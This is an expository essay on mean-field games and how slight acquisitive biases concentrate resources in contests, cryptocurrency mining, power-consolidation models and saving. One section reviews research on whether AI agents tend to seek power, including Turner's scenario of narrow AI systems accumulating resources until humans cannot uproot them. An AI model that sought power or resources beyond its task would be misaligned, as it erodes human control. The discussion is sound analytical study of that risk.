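# Mean-Field Games and Resource Concentration in Large Populations of Learning Agents

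## The question and the model: many agents, one distribution, a slight bias

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of decision-making in a very large population. Each agent responds to the distribution of all the others, meaning the fraction in each possible situation, but is too small to change that distribution alone. Economists use these models to study saving and trade, engineers use them for electricity grids and road traffic, and other researchers use them to study how people reduce their contacts during an epidemic. More recently, computer scientists have combined them with reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn from rewards by trial and error, because games with thousands of separate learners are otherwise nearly impossible to solve.

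The case for replacing a crowd by its distribution is mostly arithmetic. Take 100 agents, each holding between zero and nine units of some resource. The holdings can fall in $10^{100}$ ways, and an agent that tried to plan for all of them would never finish. But suppose the agents are exchangeable, so that swapping any two of them leaves the game as it was. Then an agent has no reason to care who holds what. Ten numbers are enough: the fraction of the population holding zero units, the fraction holding one, and so on up to nine. In a large population individual luck also tends to average out, so these fractions follow a predictable path, and one typical agent can plan against that path. (With finitely many agents the answer is only approximate, with an error that shrinks as the population grows.)

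The mean-field idea comes from physicists, who studied materials with countless interacting particles by replacing all the forces between them with one average, or mean, field acting on a single particle. Around 2006, two groups independently applied the idea to agents that plan ahead: the French mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and the control engineers Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines. Economists had by then studied games with a continuum of players for about forty years. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning in Mean Field Games* that the newer approach models one representative player and one distribution instead of the continuum itself, which avoids considerable mathematical difficulty when the game involves randomness.

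### The game as a loop

In discrete time the model has few ingredients. An agent has a state $x$, for instance its current holdings, and picks an action $a$. Its policy $\pi_t(a \mid x)$ gives the probability of each action in each state at time $t$. The population has a distribution $\mu_t$ over states. The reward $r(x,a,\mu)$ and the probability $p(x' \mid x,a,\mu)$ of moving to a new state $x'$ may both depend on that distribution. The game is then a loop:

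1. Fix a guess for the whole path of the distribution, $\mu_0, \mu_1, \dots, \mu_T$.
2. Solve one agent's problem against that path, by finding the policy that maximizes its expected total reward $J(\pi;\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(x_t,a_t,\mu_t)\right]$.
3. Let everyone follow that policy, and recompute the path from $\mu_{t+1}(x') = \sum_{x,a} \mu_t(x)\,\pi_t(a \mid x)\,p(x' \mid x,a,\mu_t)$.
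4. If the new path matches the guess, stop. Otherwise take the new path as the guess and go back to step 2.

A mean-field equilibrium is a policy and a distribution such that the policy is best against the distribution, and the distribution results when everyone follows the policy. The standard illustration, which Laurière and colleagues also use, is a moving crowd. Each walker heads for a target and dislikes effort, and moving through dense patches takes extra effort. If we guess where the crowd will be, find the best route for one walker given that guess, and send everybody along it, the crowd generally ends up somewhere other than where we guessed.

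A smaller example can be checked by hand. Each agent decides whether to visit a fishing ground. A visitor catches $1-m$, where $m$ is the fraction of the population that visits, and an agent that stays at home gets 0.2 from its garden. If the first guess is $m=0$, a visit appears to yield 1, so everybody goes. Now $m=1$ and the catch is zero, so everybody stays at home, and the loop alternates between the two forever. The equilibrium is $m=0.8$, with each agent visiting with probability 0.8. Visiting and staying at home then both yield 0.2, so nobody gains by switching. The loop defines this equilibrium, but running it naively may never find it. In this example, averaging each new guess with the earlier ones fixes the problem.

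In mean-field control, a single planner controls the same population and maximizes the average payoff. This average is $m(1-m) + 0.2(1-m)$, which peaks at 0.36 when $m=0.4$, compared with 0.2 in the game. The difference of 0.16 per agent is waste, which arises because each visitor counts its own catch but ignores how much it reduces the catches of other visitors. The controlled population is therefore the natural benchmark in models of resource competition, since it distinguishes poverty caused by scarce resources from poverty caused by agents fighting over them.

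Most of the mathematical literature uses continuous time, where two coupled equations replace steps 2 and 3. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation runs backwards from the end of the game. Given a forecast of the crowd, it gives the highest total reward an agent can still obtain from each state at each moment, which determines the agent's best action. The Fokker-Planck equation runs forwards from the starting distribution and describes how the population moves between states under those best actions and random noise. Neither equation can be solved on its own, because the agent's plan depends on where the crowd will go and the crowd's movement depends on the plan.

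A mean-field game can model inequality even though all its agents are subject to the same rules. Holdings are part of each agent's state, so exchangeable agents can end up with very different amounts. To include both biased and unbiased agents, a modeller can make the agent's type part of the state too. In a stationary version of the game, the distribution stays fixed while individuals keep moving through it, so holdings can remain permanently unequal while the agents who hold the most change.

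A mean-field game assumes that no single agent can affect the aggregate. If one agent comes to hold, say, a tenth of all resources, it can move the aggregate by itself, and the assumption fails. A pure mean-field game can therefore show a tendency towards extreme concentration but cannot properly describe the outcome. Modellers who want to study that outcome add a major player, an agent large enough to shift the distribution that all the small ones face.

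### From one power-seeker to many slightly greedy agents

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) opens with a scenario in which thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for people's attention and resources, much as Facebook's already does, until nobody can uproot them, though no single system takes over. Turner calls the scenario too specific to come true in detail, but it raises the general question of who ends up with the resources when each agent in a large population has a slight acquisitive bias, meaning a small extra weight on holding or gaining resources beyond what its task needs.

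The best-known related theorems concern a single agent. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the best reward an agent could still obtain, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove, under certain symmetry conditions, that if the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. They only conjecture that optimal agents also accumulate resources at others' expense. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. For example, suppose Pac-Man has one way to die and two ways to survive, and the utilities 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to these three outcomes. A softmax chooser, which picks better options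 with higher probability but not always, favours survival in four of the six possible assignments.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that counting rearrangements reveals little about the goals that training produces. If shutdown is replaced by a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there. He adds that wanting some power is far less than wanting enough to disempower humanity, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are also sympathetic to this point. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim by showing that agents with randomly drawn goals more often choose a strictly larger set of prospects. But he also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options, and he expects the claim to predict little where no agent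 can get near absolute power.

A large population of weak optimizers, agents that lean towards better options but often pick worse ones, is about as far from absolute power as possible. Tarsney's caveat therefore applies fully, and the single-agent theorems do not answer most of the question.

For a start, they concern options, which need not be scarce. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking anything from the others. He leaves open when power becomes rivalrous. Stavrianos extended the single-agent definition to several agents, starting from the observation that the intuition of agents "fighting over resources" had no formal statement. There is some experimental evidence that scarcity matters. When Harris forbade two simulated agents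 on a grid from occupying the same square, far-sighted agents came into sharper conflict over which positions were worth having, while short-sighted agents came into closer agreement. The simulations involved only two agents rather than a population, but the result suggests that the direction of the effect can depend on how far ahead the agents look.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact when they are not learning and wrong when they are all learning at once. Step 2 of the mean-field loop is the first case. It holds the distribution fixed, so the typical agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem, and a power-seeking theorem may well apply to it. Step 3 then changes the distribution, and with it the options that made the roomier action attractive, so an action that keeps many options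 open for one agent may leave very few open once every agent has taken it.

The theorems also don't establish how much a slight bias changes the outcome. Four deals out of six is a count of possible goals, and it doesn't show whether an agent that prefers 1% more of something will finish with 1% more, ten times more, or the same as everyone else. That depends on whether small advantages compound, and studying this requires writing the bias down explicitly.

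### Four ways to write down a slight bias

Modellers have at least four ways of doing so, and the choice affects the answer. In each case $\beta$ is a small positive number.

- A small reward for holdings. The agent maximizes $r + \beta h$, where $r$ is its task reward and $h$ is the amount it holds. For a perfect optimizer this changes nothing wherever the task already settles the matter by a wide margin; the bias acts on close calls.
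- A slightly higher value on the prize. Agents that compete for a prize worth $V$ behave as though it were worth $(1+\beta)V$, and so each of them is willing to spend more effort on winning it.
- Slightly more patience. An agent weights a reward one step away by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.96 looks trivial, yet the usual measure of the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, goes from 20 steps to 25. Such an agent saves more without any taste for wealth as such.
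- A slight edge in exchange. The agent wins each trade or bet with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\beta$, perhaps because it bargains a little harder.

Unlike the other biases, the edge in exchange describes results rather than motives. It is also the easiest to quantify. With $\beta = 0.01$ and stakes of one unit, an agent's expected lead after 100 trades is 2 units, which an observer would not notice because luck typically moves its holdings by about 10 units either way. After 10,000 trades, the expected lead is 200 units and the typical swing from luck is 100, supposing that the agent's partners can still pay. The bias has stayed the same size, but its effect has outgrown that of luck because gains carry over from one trade to the next. In the fishing example, each day starts afresh, so a small bias cannot build up.

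### Measuring concentration

The most common measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient. Take the absolute difference between the holdings of every ordered pair of agents, add the differences up, and divide by twice the squared number of agents times the average holding:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}$$

It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and $1 - 1/n$ when one agent holds everything, which approaches 1 as the population grows. The top share is the fraction of all resources held by the richest agent, or by the richest 1% or 10%. The effective number of agents is one divided by the sum of squared resource shares. If $k$ agents split everything equally and the rest have nothing, it equals $k$.

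Ten agents with 100 units between them are enough to show why one measure will not do.

| Holdings | Gini coefficient | Richest agent's share | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten hold 10 | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Five hold 19, five hold 1 | 0.45 | 19% | 5.5 |
| One holds 55, nine hold 5 | 0.45 | 55% | 3.1 |
| One holds 100, nine hold nothing | 0.90 | 100% | 1 |

A population split into a rich half and a poor half can have the same Gini coefficient as one in which a single agent owns more than everybody else combined, and this problem gets worse as the population grows. If one agent among a million holds a tenth of all resources and the others share the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is about 0.1, which would normally indicate a very equal society. But the effective number of agents drops from a million to about 100. This is a mild case of condensation, in which a finite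 share of all resources ends up with one agent or a vanishing fraction of agents. Someone using only the Gini coefficient could easily miss it.

### Two outcomes that are easy to confuse

These measures describe how concentrated resources are in a few agents, regardless of which agents have the bias. The biased group as a whole can also gain on the unbiased agents, and the natural measure of this is the group's share of resources divided by its share of the population.

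Suppose that five of the ten agents in the table are biased. If each of the five holds 19 units, the group has 95% of the resources and a ratio of 1.9, although no single agent has even a fifth of the total. If instead one biased agent holds 55 units, the group has 75 units and a ratio of 1.5, but its other four members are no better off than the unbiased agents. If the agent with 55 units is unbiased, the biased group has a ratio of only 0.5, though the population is just as concentrated. In Turner's scenario of a world full of narrow systems, the group gains with little concentration, as humans lose ground to thousands of systems, none of which is large.

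A bias can also produce neither outcome. If a tenth of the agents in the fishing example feel an extra 0.1 for every visit, on top of what they catch, they all go fishing, and enough unbiased agents stay at home to keep $m$ at 0.8. Everybody still gets a material payoff of 0.2. If all the agents have the bias, there are no unbiased agents to offset the extra visits. Attendance rises until $1 - m + 0.1 = 0.2$, which gives $m = 0.9$, and the average material payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.11 because nine in ten agents catch half of what they would have got at home.

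## Solved models of contests for a fixed prize

In a contest, agents spend effort to raise their chance or share of a fixed prize. An agent with a slight bias can push out all the others, whereas in the fishing example the same bias raises nobody's income, because a day of fishing and a day of gardening are worth the same. Whether the others are pushed out depends mostly on how the cost of effort rises, how many agents compete, and whether an agent that stops competing keeps what it already has.

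### A difference of 0.1% in the lottery contest

The standard model is the lottery contest, or Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Effort works like buying raffle tickets: an agent's chance of winning (or its share, if the prize is divisible) is its own effort $x_i$ divided by everybody's total effort $X$. If the prize is worth $V_i$ to agent $i$ and each unit of effort costs 1, the payoff, which *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) states for any constant cost per unit, is

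$$U_i = V_i\,\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i .$$

An extra unit of effort raises the agent's share by $(X - x_i)/X^2$, so the agent keeps adding effort until $V_i (X-x_i)/X^2 = 1$. Rearranging gives its share in equilibrium, and since the shares of $n$ agents must add up to one, total effort follows:

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{X}{V_i}, \qquad X = \frac{n-1}{\sum_i 1/V_i}.$$

*Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) solves the game for any number of agents, who may differ in how much they value the prize or in their ability to win it. An agent that values the prize at less than $X$ spends nothing, and the formula then applies to the remaining agents.

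If 1,000 agents compete, and half value the prize at 1 and half at 1.001, total effort is 0.9995. Each agent with the higher valuation gets a share of about 0.0015, three times the share of about 0.0005 that each of the others gets, even though their valuations differ by only 0.1%. This example is worked here from the formula and does not come from a published study.

This happens because a large crowd competes until its total effort is almost worth the prize. An agent's share, $1 - X/V_i$, is therefore small. For an average agent among 1,000 it is 0.1%, so a bias of 0.1% is as large as the share the agent would have won without it.

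If the difference exceeds about 0.2%, the less eager half drops out. More generally, if $m$ agents value the prize a fraction $\beta$ more than the rest do, the rest drop out once $\beta$ exceeds $1/(m-1)$. If half of a million agents are eager, a difference of just over two parts in a million is enough. So as the population grows towards the mean-field limit, any bias, however small, is eventually enough if a fixed fraction of the agents has it.

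In this example, the eager agents gain as a group. With the 0.1% difference, they hold 75% of the prize, 1.5 times their share of the population, but the effective number of agents only falls from 1,000 to 800. Even after the others have dropped out, the effective number is 500, and no single agent holds more than 0.2% of the prize.

The result is different if only one agent has the bias. Among 1,000 agents, a lone agent with a 0.1% bias gets about twice the average share. Among a million, it gets about 0.1% of the whole prize, which is a thousand times the average. Its share approaches $\beta/(1+\beta)$ as the number of rivals grows. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, proved a similar result for differences in cost, which are equivalent to differences in valuation. If a miner with unit cost $c_i$ takes part, a miner with a lower cost $c_j$ must hold at least $1 - c_j/c_i$ of the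 total mining power. A miner whose costs are 20% lower than an active competitor's therefore has at least 20% of the mining power. A lone agent with a bias of any fixed size is thus too large for the mean-field assumption, since its share doesn't shrink to zero as the population grows.

Contestants are less likely to take part when they value the prize unequally. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used this to explain why few parties lobby for a political favour and why they spend little compared with what it is worth. In a lottery contest with equal valuations, two contestants spend half the value of the prize in total, and 1,000 contestants spend 99.9% of it.

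A bias in how agents value the prize doesn't change their shares of it if they all have the same bias. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) gives the effort of each of $n$ identical agents as $(n-1)/(n^2c)$ for a prize worth 1, where $c$ is the cost of a unit of effort. Raising every agent's valuation by 0.1% has the same effect as lowering $c$ by about 0.1%, so each agent spends about 0.1% more and its expected share of the prize is still $1/n$.

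This raises total spending from 0.999 to 0.999999 when 1,000 agents compete for a prize worth 1, so the population's net gain falls by a factor of a thousand, from 0.001 to 0.000001. With a shared bias of 0.2%, the agents together spend slightly more than the prize is worth. A planner would divide the prize equally and let nobody spend anything, so even without any bias, the contest wastes nearly all of the prize's value.

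### The curvature of costs

All of these results assume that the thousandth unit of effort costs the same as the first. Suppose instead that the cost of effort is $x_i^2/2$, so that each extra unit costs more than the one before. The same steps give

$$s_i = \frac{V_i}{V_i + X^2}.$$

With 1,000 agents, $X^2$ is about 999, so $V_i$ has little effect on the denominator. Nobody drops out, and the difference in shares falls from threefold to about 0.1% in favor of the eager agents, which is the size of the original bias.

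Between these two cases there is a continuous range. If effort costs $x_i^k/k$, the percentage difference in shares is roughly the percentage difference in valuations divided by $(k-1) + 1/n$, as long as the result is small. For $n = 1{,}000$ and a bias of 0.1%:

| Cost of effort | Difference in shares |
|---|---|
| Quadratic, $k = 2$ | 0.1% |
| $k = 1.1$ | 1% |
| $k = 1.01$ | 9% |
| Linear, $k = 1$ | threefold |

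So the exponent on the cost of effort matters far more than whether the bias is 0.1% or 0.2%. It also determines whether population size matters. With linear costs, only the $1/n$ term limits the amplification, so the amplification grows with the population, whereas with quadratic costs it stays close to 1 in any large population.

If the cost per unit of effort falls with scale, agents can exclude each other even without a bias. In the model by Arnosti and Weinberg, economies of scale of degree $\alpha > 1$ mean that every participant must hold at least $1 - 1/\alpha$ of the market, which leaves room for at most $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ participants. With $\alpha = 1.01$, which is very close to constant costs, at most 101 miners can take part, even if a thousand identical ones want to. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) gives the same minimum share for contests in which doubling effort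 more than doubles a contestant's weight in the lottery. If the exponent on effort is above 2 for every contestant, each active one would need more than half of the total, and no equilibrium in fixed efforts exists.

In the linear case, however, agents have very little incentive to stay at the equilibrium. In the example with 1,000 agents, an unbiased agent that mistakenly tripled its effort would lose about a millionth of the prize, or a thousandth of an average share. With quadratic costs, the same mistake would lose it about two average shares. Agents therefore have the least incentive to find the equilibrium in the case where it magnifies a bias the most. A weak optimizer that can't detect such small differences would probably not reproduce the threefold gap, or would take very long to do so.

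### Cryptocurrency mining as a mean-field game

The lottery contest happens only once, but a model can show whether advantages build up only if agents carry their winnings into the next round. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (Li, Reppen and Sircar, 2019) does this for Bitcoin. Miners use computers to search for the solution to a puzzle by brute force, and whoever finds it adds the next block of transactions to the ledger and collects a reward. The network adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep the average rate of rewards fixed at about one every ten minutes, however much computing power the miners use, so mining is an indefinitely repeated contest for a fixed prize.

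Each miner has wealth $w$ and chooses an effort $a$, its computing power. There are $M+1$ miners with average effort $\bar a$, and $D$ is the average time between rewards in the whole network. A miner then wins rewards at the rate

$$\frac{a}{D\,(a + M\bar a)},$$

which is its share of all computing power divided by $D$. In a pure mean-field game, one miner's own effort would vanish from the denominator. Li and colleagues keep it there by treating $M$ as a large but finite number, so each miner is small without being entirely negligible.

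The miner continuously pays $c$ per unit of effort for electricity and occasionally wins a reward worth $p$. Its wealth therefore changes by $dw = -c\,a\,dt + p\,dN$, where $N$ counts the rewards it has won. The miner wants to maximize the expected utility of its wealth at a fixed final date.

Let $v(t,w)$ be the highest expected utility that a miner with wealth $w$ can still reach at time $t$. The benefit of a reward is $v(t,w+p) - v(t,w)$, and dividing it by the benefit of one more unit of money gives the reward's worth to this miner in money, $R(w)$. The best effort is

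$$a^* = -M\bar a + \sqrt{\frac{M\bar a\,R(w)}{D\,c}}$$

whenever this is positive, and zero otherwise. This is the best response of the lottery contest again, with $R(w)/(Dc)$ in place of the valuation $V_i$. A miner's wealth matters only through how much a reward is worth to it.

With exponential utility, $U(w) = -e^{-\gamma w}/\gamma$, a person's wealth doesn't affect how much they would pay for a given gamble, and $R$ equals $(1-e^{-\gamma p})/\gamma$ at every level of wealth. Li and colleagues solve this case exactly, letting miners borrow without interest so that they can continue even with negative wealth. All miners choose the same constant effort and have the same chance of winning each reward, regardless of wealth. Their wealth still spreads out because some are luckier than others.

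Under power utility, $U(w) = w^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, people worry less about a gamble of a given size as they become richer. Li and colleagues combine it with a limit on liquidity, so a miner whose wealth reaches zero can't pay for electricity and leaves the game permanently. A miner close to ruin values each unit of money very highly, so its $R$ is small. They prove that there is always a positive level of wealth below which a miner does best to stop mining. Richer miners put in more effort and win more often.

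The differences in $R$ that produce this result are small. The main numerical example has $\gamma = 0.8$, rewards worth 3 and about 1,000 miners, whose starting wealth averages 90 with a standard deviation of 5. At the end of the game, when $v$ equals $U$, a reward is worth 2.961 to a miner with 90 units and 2.965 to a miner with 100. (Li and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it follows from their utility function.) The gap is 0.13%, a little more than the bias that tripled an agent's share in the lottery contest of the same size. Their result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that costs are linear. With quadratic costs, the same gap in the value of a reward would change the chance of winning it by only about 0.13%.

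Li and colleagues can't solve this version by hand, so they run the mean-field loop on a computer, starting from a guess for the path of average effort. A population this large makes the loop unstable, so they give the old guess 99.9% of the weight in each new one.

During the game, most miners drift towards lower wealth and cluster there, while a minority moves upwards. The share of miners with more than 100 units grows from about 2% to 18%, and their share of all current profits from 4% to 41%. Li and colleagues fairly describe this as the rich getting richer, but the group's share of profits grew mostly because more miners joined it. Its members earned about 2 times the average profit per head at the start and 2.3 times at the end. At least eight in nine of those above 100 units at the end had started below that level, so chance must have played a large part in who became rich. An average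 miner wins about 13 rewards during the game, and ordinary luck moves that by three or four in either direction. The outcome is also far from condensation, since about a fifth of the miners moved ahead.

A higher Bitcoin price strengthens the effect. Poorer miners lose money faster, and more miners end up with at least 110 units. Under power utility $R$ is approximately $p - \gamma p^2/2w$, so doubling the price roughly doubles the percentage gap between what a reward is worth to a rich miner and to a poor one. Competition weakens the effect, with fewer miners rising above 100 units when $M$ is larger, but it also raises the wealth a miner needs before mining makes sense. At time 30 (of 90), that threshold is about 75 units with $M = 1{,}000$ and about 90 with $M = 10{,}000$.

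Li and colleagues then add one miner that has cheaper electricity, is indifferent to risk and never runs short of cash. This miner is a major player, since the small miners all have to respond to its effort. When the small miners are also almost indifferent to risk, its share of rewards roughly equals its cost advantage, so with 10% lower costs it earns about 10% of all rewards, in line with the bound from Arnosti and Weinberg. In the version with power utility and ruin, its share rises from about 1% with no cost advantage to 35% when its costs are 35% lower.

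Profits are far more concentrated than rewards. The low-cost miner takes 86% of all profits when its cost advantage is 25%, and 93% when it is 35%, because the small miners compete away almost everything they earn while the low-cost miner keeps its margin. Li and colleagues suggest cost advantages as one reason a few companies dominate actual mining.

The first of those figures, the 1%, is the most informative about slight biases. A miner with the same costs as everyone else still gets about ten times the average share because it doesn't mind risk. It values a reward at the full 3 units, about 1.3% more than a typical competitor does, which is too small a difference to count as a desire to dominate.

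For some years it was unclear whether the equilibrium that Li and colleagues had computed was guaranteed to exist. *Mean Field Games of Control and Cryptocurrency Mining* (García, Sircar and Soner, 2025) proved that it is, in both discrete and continuous time, as long as effort, initial wealth and utility are bounded. The proof is difficult because a miner has no best choice if everyone else stops mining. Any positive effort then wins every reward, so a smaller positive effort is always better than a larger one, but zero effort wins nothing. García and colleagues add a small constant to the total effort, prove that an equilibrium exists, and then shrink the constant to zero while showing that average effort stays above a positive minimum.

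They also solved a discrete-time version of the game exactly, rather than approximating the two continuous-time equations, using 300 periods, $M = 1{,}000$ and a square-root utility function. Miners again drop out below a threshold that changes over time. A small percentage becomes steadily richer, and the majority eventually leaves with comparatively little. The method reached the same equilibrium from every constant starting guess they tried, which suggests that the equilibrium is unique, though they did not prove this. The agreement between the two methods makes a numerical artefact unlikely, but it does not test the economic assumptions, since costs are linear in both.

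### A contest for power that wears off

Unlike mining effort, which is used up immediately, political influence, armies and market position last longer but decay without upkeep. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a contest over assets of this kind and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about large populations.

There are $N$ lineages of players. Each player inherits some amount of power $x_i$, between zero and a cap, and part of it wears off. The player can invest to replace or increase it, and building power quickly costs disproportionately more than building it slowly. The players then fight over one unit of resources, and player $i$ wins with probability

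$$s_i = \frac{e^{\lambda x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda x_j}} .$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how decisive power is. At $\lambda = 0$ the winner is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the strongest player wins almost every time. The same softmax rule describes weak optimizers, but here it picks the winner, and the players optimize perfectly. Extra power raises player $i$'s chance of winning, $s_i$, at the rate $\lambda s_i (1-s_i)$, which the player compares with the marginal cost of upkeep. The incentive to add power is strongest when $s_i = 1/2$ and weak when the player is far ahead or far behind.

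These incentives lead closely matched players to drive each other's power upwards without anyone getting ahead, which economists call the Red Queen effect. Players who have fallen far behind give up and let their power decay, which is the discouragement effect. Papazyan proves that the population can only settle in one of four kinds of state: everybody holds full power, nobody holds any, a group of oligarchs holds full power while the rest have none, or there is a single dictator, possibly with less than full power. Because the players are identical, the unequal states can arise from differences in starting power alone.

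When everybody holds full power, each player wins with probability $1/N$. Equality at full power is therefore stable only if

$$\frac{(N-1)\,\lambda}{N^2} > \text{marginal cost of upkeep}.$$

The left-hand side shrinks roughly like $\lambda/N$. In one of Papazyan's numerical examples, $\lambda$ is 4, the marginal cost of upkeep at full power is 0.3 and the cap is 1. Equality holds with 12 players, where the left-hand side is 0.306, but breaks down with 13, where it is 0.284. His formula for the threshold rounds up to 13, although the condition already fails there. He builds on a two-player model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which competition between evenly matched sides keeps a society equal. In his version, competition keeps small groups equal but overwhelms all the players in large ones.

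Papazyan doesn't study acquisitive bias, but we can add a slight one to his model. Suppose every player enjoys power for its own sake, so that each unit is worth an extra 0.02 to its holder. This adds 0.02 to the left-hand side of the condition, so equality now survives with 13 players ($0.284 + 0.02 = 0.304$) and fails with 14. This shared bias makes equality slightly more robust because it gives players a reason to maintain their power when the contest alone no longer does. Total upkeep rises, while the players' chances of winning remain equal.

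The outcome changes if only some of the players have the bias. In a contest between 13 players at full power, seven with the bias and six without, only the seven find upkeep worthwhile. The other six let their power slip. As they fall behind, their incentive to catch up weakens further, and they end up with nothing. The seven then win 98% of the time between them. With 12 players, the same bias would have changed nothing, because everybody would have kept full power anyway. Near a tipping point like this, a slight bias can determine which players keep their power, even if it has little influence on when the tipping point arrives.

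Unequal states remain stable in larger groups than equal states do, but they also become unstable when the group is large enough. With the same values, Papazyan's conditions give the following stable states.

| Players | Everybody at full power | Possible size of a smaller group at full power | Nobody holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | stable | 1 to 9 | stable |
| 20 | unstable | 1 to 12 | stable |
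| 100 | unstable | 1 to 10 | stable |
| 600 | unstable | 1 | stable |
| 1,000 | unstable | none | stable |

The limit is 12 because a player keeps up full power only if $\lambda s_i(1-s_i)$ exceeds 0.3, which requires a winning chance of at least 8.2%, and only 12 players can have that at once. (Papazyan's printed formula for the largest stable oligarchy gives 26 with these values, which his own stability condition rules out.) Economies of scale produce the same kind of minimum share in the lottery contest. Here, an extra unit of power costs about the same to maintain for anyone near the top, but with $\lambda = 4$ it multiplies a player's weight in the contest by 55, so each additional unit of weight costs less the more weight a player already has.

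Papazyan's main claim is that power becomes concentrated in a few people in any sufficiently large society with unchecked political competition, which he presents as a foundation for the "iron law of oligarchy" that the sociologist Robert Michels proposed in 1911. The table supports a weaker claim. Powerless players still win occasionally, and a dictator needs more power to stay ahead of all of them combined as their number grows. When $\lambda = 4$, the dictator needs about 0.58 more units for every tenfold increase in population. If the cap is 1, even a dictator can't keep up with more than 614 players. Papazyan has to let the cap grow without limit for dictatorships and small oligarchies to survive at every population size.

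The last column is the more serious problem for the headline claim. With these values, the state in which nobody holds power is stable with four or more players, and it is the only stable state with more than 614. It is perfectly equal, since everybody wins with probability $1/N$, and a planner would choose it because nobody spends anything on the contest. Removing the cap doesn't destabilize it. Papazyan's results therefore show that a large society that is already unequal can stay unequal, and that one where everybody is powerful cannot last. They don't show that a large society in which nobody has started accumulating power will drift into oligarchy.

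Papazyan's conclusion also depends on the size of the prize. The main model divides one unit of resources among the players, however many there are. In an appendix, he lets resources grow with the population and finds that equality at full power remains stable if they grow fast enough. With the same values, slightly more than 0.075 units per additional player is sufficient. He notes that the evidence mostly suggests economies grow roughly in proportion to their populations, so whether equality survives would depend mainly on resources per person rather than on population size alone.

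Patience can reverse the result. The players in Papazyan's model care only about their own period. If they looked ahead but remained fairly impatient, the result would stay the same. If they were extremely patient, equality at full power would become the only stable state, because building up power takes a finite time and its benefits last forever. A bias towards patience would therefore promote equality in this contest if everybody had enough of it, whereas in models of saving it tends to favour those who have it.

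Raising $\lambda$ makes power more decisive, so in an unequal society the strong outrun the weak faster. But it also gives evenly matched players a stronger reason to keep up with each other. Doubling $\lambda$ from 4 to 8 raises the largest stable group of equals from 12 to 25.

### Why more rivals help in one model and hurt in the other

Li and colleagues find that competition reduces the concentration of wealth, while Papazyan finds that it destroys equality. In both models, adding contestants for a fixed prize lowers the return on each one's effort, and the weaker ones stop making an effort first. The models differ in what happens to agents after they stop.

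With ten times as many miners, each wins on average 0.4 rewards instead of 4 by time 30, so mining changes each miner's wealth less and the wealth distribution stays closer to where it began. A miner that switches off its computers keeps its money, but in Papazyan's contest, power decays unless players keep investing. More rivals make that investment less worthwhile, and the power of any player that stops investing falls to zero.

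The two papers also measure different things. Li and colleagues measure how many miners become rich. Competition would have seemed less benign if they had measured who wins the rewards. With $M = 10{,}000$, a miner needs about 90 units of wealth, the average starting amount, to take part, so roughly half of the population has stopped mining by time 30 and wins nothing.

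## Solved models of saving: small differences in patience or in taste for wealth

Effort spent in a contest is gone, but savings earn a return that can also be saved, so a slight difference between two agents compounds for as long as both keep saving. In the simplest models, the more patient agent eventually owns everything, and much of the later work is about what prevents this.

### Savers as a mean-field game

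Economists were modelling large populations of savers well before mean-field games had a name. Achdou, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Income and Wealth Distribution in Macroeconomics*, rewrote the standard model in the newer language, with Lasry and Lions among the co-authors. A continuum of people differ in wealth $a$ and income $y$, and income jumps at random between a low and a high level, as when somebody loses a job and later finds another. Each person chooses consumption $c$ to maximize lifetime utility, with a discount rate $\rho$ that sets how quickly the weight on future utility falls. Wealth can't drop below a borrowing limit, and otherwise changes by

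$$\dot a = y + r a - c .$$

People affect one another only through the interest rate $r$, which responds to total saving but not to any one person's. So the modeller can run the mean-field loop on a guessed path for $r$ and stop once total savings match the assets available. Economists call the result a general equilibrium and rarely mention games. But Carmona (2020) points out in *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* that checking whether markets clear is very similar to checking whether a guessed distribution reproduces itself.

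### Why the most patient household ends up with all the capital

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey guessed that a society whose members differ in patience would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed a version of this for households that face no risk and can't borrow. In the model's only constant equilibrium, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

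A household saves if the return on capital exceeds its discount rate and draws down its savings if the return is lower. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less output than the last, so the return falls until it reaches the lowest discount rate in the population, where nobody wants to save more. At that return, the most patient household keeps its capital constant while all the others run theirs down. This happens however small the difference in patience is, so a household that discounts at 4.001% eventually loses everything to one that discounts at 4%.

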